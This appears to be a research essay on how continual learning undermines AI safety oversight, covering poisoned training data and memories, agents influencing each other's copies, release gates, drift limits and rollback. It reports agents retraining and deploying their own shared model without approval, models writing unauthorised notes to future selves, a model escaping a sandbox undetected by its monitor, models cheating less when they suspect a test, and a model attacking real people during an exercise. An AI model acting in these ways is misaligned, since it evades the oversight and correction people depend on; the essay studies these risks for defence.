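Suppose a screening program gives every item a suspicion score. Clean items average 0, poisoned items average $\delta$, and individual scores typically vary by $\sigma$. If the screener looks at $n$ poisoned items together, their combined score stands out from chance by

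$$z = \frac{n\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{n}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, a single item scores 0.2 standard deviations above average, which gives the screener almost no evidence, but a group of 400 scores 4 standard deviations above average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

But the screener has to know which items belong together. If those 400 are mixed with 40,000 clean ones and the screener only checks the total, the signal falls to 0.4 standard deviations. With a complete dataset, the screener can search for suspicious groups, for example by topic or account. Spreading the material over several weeks and many accounts makes such groups much harder to find.

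The accidental safeguard also helped against poisoned data. A company that retrained every three months could search three months of data together before any of it changed the model. On a five-hour cycle, the first batch has already changed the weights by the time the second arrives. The company can still keep old batches and search them together, but it will find some attacks only after the model has learned from them.

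Memories raise a similar problem, because several notes can together do harm that none would do alone. Some attacks in *MemPoison* work only if the system retrieves several notes at once, each plausible by itself. A filter that checks each note as the system saves it could approve them all. These attacks are also harder to carry out, since they fail if any of the notes is missing.

Even a complete dataset is hard to screen. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data that did little by itself. If the same thing happens across successive updates, no batch can be permanently cleared as safe,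 because its effect may depend on what the model learns later.

### How a change could spread

A popular model runs as thousands of copies at once, each working on a different conversation or task. Copies of a frozen model without memory can influence each other only through the outside world, for example when a person pastes one copy's output into another's chat. Continual learning could connect copies directly. Several agents may read and write the same notes, as Claude Code's helper agents do when they share a CLAUDE.md file, or a company may combine what every copy has learned into one update.

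For shared notes, the arithmetic is the same as for an infection. Suppose $k$ other copies read what an affected copy writes, and a share $q$ of them adopt it and pass it on. Each affected copy then affects, on average,

$$R = kq$$

others. The change spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. If 1,000 agents share a store, $R$ is 2 even when only one reader in 500 passes the change on. A private memory contains the problem better, because its only readers are later sessions with the same user. A shared update needs no chain at all, since everyone receives the new checkpoint.

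The continual-learning essay summarises an argument by Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, who thinks some values are much more likely to spread than others. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to care what later copies value, because copies that share its values would help it get what it wants, whereas most values give a copy no particular reason to care. So even if influence-seeking values are rare at first, they are the most likely to be written into shared notes or training data. Mallen adds that most long-term influence-seeking values are dangerous.

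The argument is plausible, but it depends on such values arising and on other copies adopting them. Habits can also spread without any motive, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did. When copies share updates, I expect rewarded habits like flattery to be more common than values that a model spreads on purpose, though those values could do more harm.

### What people have seen so far

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes the closest observed match to Mallen's argument, chatbot personas that spread through people. The personas persuade users to bring them up in many chats, share prompts that recreate them, and post descriptions of them online. They tend to value their own survival, as Mallen would predict.

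There are also several cases of agents influencing each other through text:

- METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had influenced each other's actions through a shared message board.
- Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes a separate case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work on tasks together.
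- In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with a group of live agents, and saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another.
- Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves*, reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries with unauthorised instructions in one training run of an unreleased model. The summaries were meant to let the model continue a long task after its context was cleared, and at least one of the instructions changed its later behaviour.

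These cases make spread through shared memory more believable, because they show that agents act on what other agents, or their own earlier contexts, have written. They don't show values passing between copies through a product's memory feature or through weight updates made during use, so that part is still conjecture. The essay's concern about using one copy of a model to monitor another is also conjecture. If both copies can read a shared memory that people can't, one could leave signals there for the other. But if the monitor can't read the memory, it has less information than the agent it is supposed to check.

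### An agent that retrained its own model

An agent can also change other copies by changing the weights they share. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes an experiment where this happened during routine maintenance. In the self-hosted system it used, one open model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

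Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem. The instruction did not mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It decided that the shared model was at fault, fine-tuned it and installed the result, which then powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

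Fine-tuning was a fairly sensible repair, since the model had never seen the language. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

The retraining could also change more than the agent needed to fix. In Irregular's demonstrations, an updated model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without the original source. Retraining by an agent also removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change reached every service that ran on the shared model. An agent that chooses its own training data could train on material an outsider had planted, although Irregular's experiment did not involve an attacker.

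Irregular recommends controls over whether a task allows an agent to modify the model, and over how the modified model is evaluated and approved. Permission to train and permission to deploy can each be reasonable for a coding agent, but an agent with both can change the model for everyone who uses it without anyone approving the change.

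## Why a test before release stops describing the system

After the agent in Irregular's experiment installed a retrained model, any earlier safety report on the service described a model that was no longer in use. Evaluators who test a system before release assume that people will use that same system. Pacchiardi and colleagues divide this assumption into two parts. Temporal invariance means that the system gives the same range of answers to a question in June as it did in January. User invariance means that it gives the same range of answers to every user.

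Learning in shared weights breaks temporal invariance, and separate memories break user invariance even if the weights never change. In his essay about CodeBot for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, describes how ordinary use can make a test out of date. Evaluators find that CodeBot has little ability to exploit security flaws. After release, security researchers discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns from these conversations, but the evaluators' report still gives the old result.

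### State, profile and trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its internal state, which includes its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. Leaving out their separate count of sessions, the idea is

$$y_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_t, x_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the state when message $x_t$ arrives, $y_t$ is the reply, drawn at random from the replies that the state makes possible, and $r_t$ is the feedback. The update rule $U$ computes the next state from these four. In a frozen system $z_t$ always equals $z_0$, so a test of $z_0$ covers the only state that users will encounter.

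The state can contain billions of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as behaviour. Psychologists have a similar problem, so they describe people by fairly stable traits instead of by their genes and life history. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise describe a system by a behavioural profile, $b_t$, which consists of its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). As the system learns, its profile changes along a trajectory from $b_0$ to $b_1$, $b_2$ and so on. Copies that start with the same profile develop different ones as they interact with different users.

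The system also influences what it learns. Its replies affect what the user says next, and an agent chooses which web page or tool to learn from.

The profile deliberately leaves out the system's tools and permissions, and particular facts it has learned, such as a password. This makes profiles comparable across systems, but an agent that has picked up a password and gained permission to install software could do much more harm without any change in its profile. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, defines the state more broadly, to include tools, skills and how work is routed between agents. It examines whether the system remains safe after each change, including the choice of which lessons to keep.

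### Why evaluators can't test every version

Repeating the tests after every update could take an impractical amount of computing. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day. If a safety evaluation took one hour on one machine, testing them all would require 30,000 machines running constantly. Chan's other scenario, a learning assistant for half of the world's adults, would require far more.

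Infrequent tests can miss drops in performance. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested small networks after every update and found that their performance dropped sharply just after they switched to a new task. The drops were temporary, so a test at the end of each task could miss them. Because testing after every update takes so much computation, the paper also tried testing only once every 10, 100 or 1,000 updates.

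Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after each step would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. They propose two less ambitious goals. Landscape characterisation means finding out which profiles a system could reach, how likely ordinary use is to take it there, and how easily an attacker could steer it there. Trajectory forecasting means predicting where a particular deployed copy is heading.

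For the first goal, evaluators use a sandbox, here meaning a long simulated deployment in which the system actually learns. They can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they pause learning and measure the profile. For the second goal, they use a predictive monitor, a program trained on the sandbox records to forecast later profiles from the current state and the interactions expected next.

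### One assistant, tested both ways

Suppose a company wants to release a version of CodeBot that keeps notes on each programmer. Evaluators simulate 1,000 programmers for 200 sessions each. After every 20 sessions, they suspend learning and give a copy of each programmer's assistant 100 dangerous requests, for a million in all.

At release, CodeBot refuses 98 of the 100 requests. It still refuses at least 90 at the end of 970 of the simulated deployments, but fewer than 90 at the end of the other 30. So about 3% of ordinary deployments leave CodeBot refusing fewer requests than the company wants. The evaluators may find that most of the 30 involved security work. They then play attackers and find that a determined user can get CodeBot below 90 refusals in 15 sessions.

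The same records can train a monitor to forecast refusals from CodeBot's notes. Each simulated deployment includes the notes at session 40 and how often CodeBot refused at session 100. The company holds back some of the deployments from training to check the forecasts. The forecasts are well calibrated if refusals fall below 90 in about a third of the cases where the monitor gave a one-in-three chance of that.

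After release, one real programmer's copy refuses 96 of 100 requests at session 40 and would pass an ordinary test. But its notes resemble those of simulated copies that later got worse, and the monitor estimates a 35% chance that the copy will refuse fewer than 90 by session 100. The company can stop that copy from learning and read its notes while the problem is still small.

### Chaos and hidden end states

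Forecasts like this one depend on similar copies having similar futures. In a chaotic system they don't, because a small difference $\delta_0$ grows roughly as

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose two copies differ by 0.1 percentage points in how often they refuse, and the gap doubles every ten sessions. After about 66 sessions it is 10 points. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 33 sessions. Weather forecasters face the same limit, although they understand the equations well.

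A system may also have several attractors, which are states it settles into depending on where it starts. An assistant whose notes stress caution may keep retrieving those notes and writing more like them, while another settles just as firmly into finishing every job. If every simulation starts near the first state, testers learn nothing about the second. Random variation may knock a system out of a shallow attractor, but users who reward the behaviour can make that attractor harder to leave.

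Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one simulated deployment that goes wrong proves that a bad path exists, but no number of good ones can rule it out. Suppose all 1,000 simulations of CodeBot had ended well. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). If ten million users each had a copy, 30,000 copies would go wrong at that rate. This limit holds only if the simulated programmers behave like real ones, and it doesn't cover attackers, who will deliberately look for the bad path.

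### Designing systems that are easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows how serious these obstacles are in any particular system. They recommend running sandbox tests on today's products to find out and designing learning methods with the obstacles in mind.

One suggestion is a contractive update rule, which brings two different states closer together whenever they receive the same experience:

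$$\lVert U(z) - U(z') \rVert \le c\,\lVert z - z' \rVert, \qquad c < 1$$

If $c$ is 0.9, a difference shrinks to a tenth of its size in 22 updates, so small errors in measuring the state soon stop mattering. But old lessons fade at the same rate, so a correction from 22 updates ago would have at most a tenth of its original effect unless the user repeated it. A system can also be predictable and still behave badly, since users who reward flattery could bring every copy to the same flattering state.

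Choosing the system's goals involves another tradeoff. A system driven by curiosity visits more of the possible states, which helps with mapping them, but it is also more sensitive to small differences. A system that tries to minimise surprise is steadier but may get stuck. The other suggestions are to limit how much experience a system can accumulate and to pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable.

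Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a general-purpose learner may be unable to avoid both obstacles, and say that only experiments can settle the question. That is a fair position on research priorities, but a company that wants to release such a system now would still have no way to show that it is safe.

### Early experiments with trajectories

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the nearest thing so far to a safety sandbox in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents with fixed weights collect notes from harmless household tasks, and every 20 steps gave them harmful instructions from a separate set. All seven models soon carried out more of the harmful instructions, and none returned to its starting level. Safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps, so a short simulation would have made the agents look safer than they were.

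The same thing happened with web tasks, where GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before it had notes and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the content of the notes caused the increase. The notes recorded how to finish tasks but little about when to stop. Agents that also saved notes about refusing harmful tasks were safer, but they refused more harmless requests too.

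Seven models moved in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting. However, these are averages for each model, and a forecast has to work for individual copies. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed individual agents in simulated financial trading in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. After each of five opportunities to learn, they froze each agent's notes and skills and tested a read-only copy on tasks it had never seen.

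One method, SkillOpt, lost an average of 0.53 benchmark points more of an earlier skill than an agent that learned nothing. The other eight methods lost less than that agent. In the worst tenth of SkillOpt's cases, the excess loss was 5.2 points, which contributes 0.52 points to the average, or almost all of it. The benchmark measures trading skill, but if safety failures are concentrated in the same way, evaluators will need many simulated deployments to find them.

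*ContinualDrive* (2026) applies a similar idea to changes in weights. It compares each update of a self-driving car's planner with the first deployed version, counts the cases that got worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with different random choices to separate the effect of update order from chance. Plans can score differently when tested against recorded journeys than when carried out, which is a good reason for sandboxes to include users who react.

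Forecasting is less advanced. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained programs to read a sample of a model's written reasoning and predict how often the model would repeat its answer, or how the answer would change if part of the question were missing. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context. Neither method predicts the behaviour of a system that keeps what it learns between sessions, as a company releasing CodeBot would need to do.

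### Monitors and model cards

Companies also use monitors that check a system's replies, actions or written reasoning for bad behaviour as it happens. Developers usually tune these monitors on the version they release. As the system changes, a monitor may raise alarms about things the system now handles properly, or miss new kinds of failure. Fewer alarms could mean that the system has improved or that the monitor no longer detects its failures.

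Monitors are already becoming less reliable for models that don't learn in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives figures from an AISI test of whether a model could escape from a weakly protected isolated environment while a monitor watched only its actions. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 went ahead, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

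Chan suggests two kinds of check that might still work while a system learns. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and they can monitor it about as well as a language model can, at a fraction of the cost. But developers fit a probe to one set of weights, so it may need refitting after updates. Metamorphic testing checks whether answers that should match still do. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and night, even if the laws have changed since its release. A tester could also check that a chatbot refuses the same dangerous request whether the user is polite or annoyed. According to Chan, nobody had applied either method to continual learning as of February 2026, and neither was likely to be enough.

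Documentation, like the tests it reports, stops describing a model that keeps learning. A model card is a developer's published account of what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. It refers to a named version, such as "GPT-4-0613". Barez asks whether such a model becomes a new version after a million conversations, or after ten million, and finds no natural place to draw the line. Continual learning also makes it harder to tell whether harm caused by the model came from its original training or from something it learned later.

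### Knowledge left out of training

According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), developers increasingly remove dangerous material from pretraining data so that a model never learns it. This is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats, about 8% to 9% of the total in the strictest version, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Safeguards added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long.

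That is a lot of text for an attacker to assemble, but a popular product that never stops learning might collect it from its users. Suppose each update uses 2 billion tokens of people's work and one token in a thousand concerns the missing subject. The system would see 300 million relevant tokens in 150 updates, which would take 31 days at one update every five hours. It would probably learn the subject more slowly than this suggests, because the attack text was chosen to teach the subject and most conversations aren't. Still, the company would have to filter what the system learns from as carefully as it filtered the original data.

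Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn what was filtered out. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled models' weights, which left their answers unchanged but altered how fast they learned. After 293 updates on dangerous biology questions, an unfiltered model got 68.9% of its training questions right and a filtered one got 58.5%. The rescaled filtered model got 69.3%. Two models can therefore know equally little at release but learn the missing material at very different speeds. A test of what a model knows can't reveal this difference, so evaluators would have to test how fast it learns.

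Memory features can change what a model can do more directly than retraining, because the model can reread saved material without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information could still use such information when it was placed in their context, for example by a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with retrieval.

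### Checking the mechanism instead of the behaviour

Barez compares current evaluation to a driving test for a car that will later rebuild its own engine. An inspector could instead check whether the brakes are still connected to the wheels. For a language model, that means using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to find the mechanisms that produce refusals and check after each update that they still work.

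Barez gives three reasons to prefer this. Nobody can test every possible prompt, but if 50 internal features produce refusals, a program can check those 50. If the check takes little compute, it can run after every update instead of at occasional checkpoints. It might also give earlier warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model starts failing ordinary tests.

Current interpretability methods describe a fixed model. Researchers can look for a feature in one set of weights, but they have no mature way to follow it through a million updates, a task Barez calls differential interpretability. The weights that implement refusal today may do something else next month, while other weights implement refusal instead. A check for the original feature could then raise a false alarm about a model that still refuses reliably, or pass a model in which the feature remains but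 no longer has any effect.

The second error matters because, as Zheng and colleagues' work on superficial forgetting suggests, a model can stop refusing harmful requests while it can still recognise them as dangerous. A program that checked only whether the model could recognise danger might have passed it when it was least safe. The check has to cover the whole connection from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, which is harder than watching 50 features. Barez presents the idea as a gap in research, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a system that learns in use.

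### Models that suspect a test

Release tests were becoming harder to trust even for frozen models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does, so how often it acts on the suspicion matters more.

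In Anthropic's own audit, investigators read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The score was high enough to link awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these figures don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

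A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the general-access version, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the same line for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

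Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, but bad behaviour is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, studied a test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In repeats of the test, it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

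### Learning from the tests

A system that learns in use could also learn to recognise tests. Barez suggests that it might notice formal wording or systematic questioning and become more cautious in response. Chan warns that systems could adapt to any evaluation that developers run repeatedly, especially if the results feed into the learning signal.

Peralice's figures can illustrate how misleading this would be. Suppose a system cheats 34% of the time in real use and 7% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $q$ of the tests, evaluators will measure

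$$7\%\times q + 34\%\times(1-q)$$

If $q$ rises from 20% to 90% over a year, the measured rate falls from 28.6% to 9.7%. The developers would see steady improvement even though the system behaves exactly as it did before. A predictive monitor trained on those measurements would forecast more improvement.

Testing a read-only copy, as Lin and colleagues did, prevents the system from learning directly from its tests. But developers still reject versions that fail, which selects for versions that are good at passing. A system can also read about published tests on the web and save what it finds.

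Sandbox testing is also difficult because the system must keep learning between tests for the simulation to be useful, and the notes it keeps are then about simulated people. After 200 sessions, it has had many chances to notice signs that they are simulated, such as a programmer who never goes on holiday.

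## Oversight practices that would replace the lost delay

When updates are cheap, a company loses the benefits of the old delay unless it deliberately builds a separate replacement for each one.

| What slow updates provided | Practices that could replace it |
|---|---|
| Few rounds of training on users' reactions | Limits on total change from a tested version; rules about what earns reward |
| Time to notice a fault | Minimum waits and staged release; update gates; monitors that play no part in training |
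| One shared version | A fixed reference version; a stable part that all users share |
| Sessions that forgot | Readable memory with audits and expiry dates |
| Versions to restore and blame | Saved checkpoints; records of what each update learned from whom |
| Safety training that came last | A short round of safety training before every release |

Companies already use several of these practices, mostly on systems that change much more slowly than Composer.

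### Minimum waits and staged release

The most direct replacement for the lost delay is a rule requiring the company to release each update to a small group of users, wait for a fixed time (a "soak period"), and extend the update to everyone only if nothing goes wrong. The wait has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a problem. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy. A three-day wait would allow about 120 releases a year instead of 1,750.

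In April 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change to Claude Code that might make the model less capable. The company had just withdrawn an instruction that limited the length of replies. It had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found nothing wrong. It ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one test showed a 3% drop. The earlier testing missed the fault because it didn't include that test.

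Results from a small group can also be misleading. In August 2025, three infrastructure bugs reached the public even though Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups first. Its tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One of them, a routing error, grew from affecting 0.8% of one model's requests to 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change to load balancing across servers.

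Users in GPT-4o's small trial liked the faulty version. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with deception or personality, even when user trials look good. For some releases, it also plans an "alpha" phase in which volunteers give feedback. People who volunteer to test a chatbot may be very unlike the easily influenced users whom manipulation would harm most.

Waiting also conflicts with how Cursor trains, since each round requires reactions to the latest checkpoint. Cursor could update every five hours for volunteers and every three days for everyone else, which would protect most users from faults that the volunteers noticed. But each public release would contain about 14 rounds of training, so waiting alone would not reduce drift.

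### A gate for a five-hour cycle

Suppose the tested version of a model carries out 1% of dangerous requests, and the company wants its update gate to stop any version that carries out 2%. The number of test prompts it needs for each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 0.01 and 0.02. The company accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance), so $z_\alpha$ is 1.96. It wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise of this size (80% power), so $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The formula gives about 2,300 prompts.

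With 1,750 updates a year, the gate needs about 4 million replies annually for each behaviour it tests. That is few compared with the 400 million requests that Cursor's Tab model handles each day, though tests of long coding jobs would take more computing. Grading is a bigger obstacle, because a person who spent 30 seconds on each reply would need 19 hours per update for each behaviour. Another model therefore has to do most of the grading, and its mistakes will affect the gate's results.

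At 5% significance, 1,750 gates produce about 88 false alarms a year. The test detects changes in both directions, so about half of these will wrongly suggest an improvement. The rest are false warnings, almost one a week, and staff who keep investigating them may start to approve updates without looking. To get only one false alarm a year, the company would need about 5,400 prompts per version. It could instead repeat the test with new prompts after each alarm. This would leave about four false alarms a year, but the chance of catching a real rise would fall from 80% to 64%, because both tests would have to detect it.

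Retrying failed updates weakens the gate further. A version that should fail has a 20% chance of passing. If engineers respond to each failure by training and testing another equally bad version, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67% ($1 - 0.8^5$). The company therefore needs a rule requiring engineers to find the cause of a failure before they submit a new version.

### Why comparing with the previous version fails

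Now suppose each update raises harmful compliance by only 0.05 percentage points. The gate would need about 640,000 prompts per version to detect that rise reliably. With 2,300, it can't distinguish the rise from chance, so comparing each version with the previous one gives no reason to stop any update. After 20 updates, or about four days, the rate has doubled to 2%.

The gate therefore has to compare each candidate with a fixed reference version that people have tested thoroughly. The small steps then add up, so by the twentieth update the candidate is a full percentage point worse than the reference, and the gate has an 80% chance of catching it on that test alone. This also requires less testing, because the company can measure the reference once with a very large set of prompts and then needs only about 980 prompts for each candidate.

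Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with a much worse drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. Their rules approved an update if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and lost no more than five points on the other.

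In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed updates that each made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. In another, the proposed updates improved at first, then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each simulation.

| Approval rule | Gradually declining proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
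|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the first limits the total decline, but a company can still lose later improvements because the first version becomes too easy to match. Comparing each new version with every approved version limits the decline and protects those improvements. For harmful compliance, a company should always keep the original version in the comparison and add better versions as it approves them.

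When the simulated manufacturer proposed large improvements at every step, the stricter rule lowered average sensitivity over the run to 75.3%, compared with 79.0% if every proposal was approved. The rule can also let bad updates through. Feng and colleagues set it to allow an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds, which at five hours a round is up to about 23 a year.

They acknowledge that this rule can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. In their example, a manufacturer might propose an update each month, or 24 in two years. Composer could go through that many in five days.

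These rules also depend on the population staying roughly the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, comparing with every approved version gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, worse than never updating (71.2%). People's requests to a chatbot change too, so a gate needs recent requests as well as its permanent test set.

### Limiting the distance from the reference

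A gate can only test behaviours that somebody has thought of. A limit on total change gives some protection against the rest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. A company could add a second, higher limit at which learning stops.

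One possible measure is the KL divergence that Paula and colleagues used to follow three updates, averaged over a fixed set of $N$ prompts:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y p_k(y \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p_k(y \mid x_i)}{p_0(y \mid x_i)}$$

As before, $p_0$ comes from the reference model and $p_k$ from the model after $k$ updates. Here $x_i$ is a prompt and $y$ is a possible response, usually just the next token.

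A small average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a dangerous request. The reference refuses it 99% of the time, and the updated model refuses it 10% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only possible responses, the divergence on that prompt is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} \approx 3.8$$

That is a huge change, but it adds only 0.0038 to the average divergence. Suppose another update makes the model open 60% of its replies with a greeting, up from 50%. The divergence is only 0.02 on each prompt, but it occurs on every prompt, so the average is about five times as large. A limit of 0.01 on the average would therefore block the greeting update but allow the update that removed the refusals.

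The company can calculate a separate average for dangerous prompts and track the largest change on any single prompt. Neither will reveal a hidden trigger that the prompts don't contain. Distance doesn't distinguish improvement from damage, so a strict limit on it also prevents the model from learning much. Distance tracked accuracy inconsistently in Paula and colleagues' tests, so for now the measure is more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof that a model is safe.

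A model that keeps improving will eventually reach any limit on how far it may differ from its reference version, and the company will want a new reference. If the company adopts one after every routine gate, it will again be comparing each version only with the one before. It should change the reference only after a full evaluation led by people, and keep the original limit on harmful compliance.

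### Tracing and undoing an update

For each checkpoint, a company could record which conversations it trained on, which accounts they came from, how each conversation was scored and how the checkpoint performed at the gate. The Oxford essay suggests requiring such detailed logs. If a model starts to write insecure code, engineers could use the logs to check whether a few accounts supplied much of the feedback behind the change.

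The records show what data went into an update, but not what the model learned from each item, because training merges billions of tokens into one adjustment. To test whether certain data caused a problem, engineers would have to repeat the training without it. This also requires keeping the data, much of which may be private.

Saved checkpoints are useful even when nobody can find the cause of a problem. In September 2025 Anthropic reversed a change to Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers hadn't reproduced the suspected bug in that model. Storage is affordable for a shared model. Saving a checkpoint every five hours for a year takes 28 terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. For a model with a trillion weights it takes about 3,500 terabytes, so a company might keep only some of the older checkpoints.

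If a fault appeared suddenly during the last 144 updates, engineers could find the faulty update in about eight tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the model drifted gradually, no single update is at fault, so the company has to choose how far back to go, and going further back discards more useful learning.

Restoring the weights doesn't undo everything the faulty version did. Its conversations may still be in the training data, and its notes may remain in users' memory stores. The company has to set those conversations aside and review notes from that period, or the fault may return. It also has to pause learning while it restores the weights. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, long enough for four more updates on a five-hour cycle.

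### Readable memory, audits and expiry

Memory stored as text is easier to correct than weights. GitHub has built a shared memory for the agents in its coding assistant, Copilot. Each note in it cites the lines of code that support it (GitHub, 2026). For example, a note might record that a version number must match in three files and cite the line in each. GitHub instructs agents to check the cited lines before using a note, and to save a corrected version if the lines contradict it.

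GitHub's engineers tested this by planting false notes that cited irrelevant or non-existent lines of code, and the agents consistently found and corrected them. But this was an easy version of the attack, because an intruder who could also change the code could add lines that supported the false notes. Citations also don't help with personal notes, since no file can show whether a user wants to hear only agreement.

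The checks took little extra time. Developers accepted 90% of the changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. Companies are unlikely to give up memory altogether given a gain like that, so the quality of the checks matters.

According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), memories expire after 28 days, but an agent that finds a note accurate and useful can save it again, which restarts the 28 days. Expiry therefore removes neglected notes but can leave a harmful one in place for as long as agents keep approving it. A stricter system would delete every note after a fixed time unless a person renewed it. Users would then have more work and would lose some useful notes.

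People also need to know who will receive a note and how to delete it. Copilot's permission prompt now shows whether a new memory will be private or visible to everyone who contributes to the project, according to GitHub (2026). Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that asking the agent to forget a note only counts as a vote against it. The user has to go to the settings to delete it permanently, and deleting a project note removes it for everyone.

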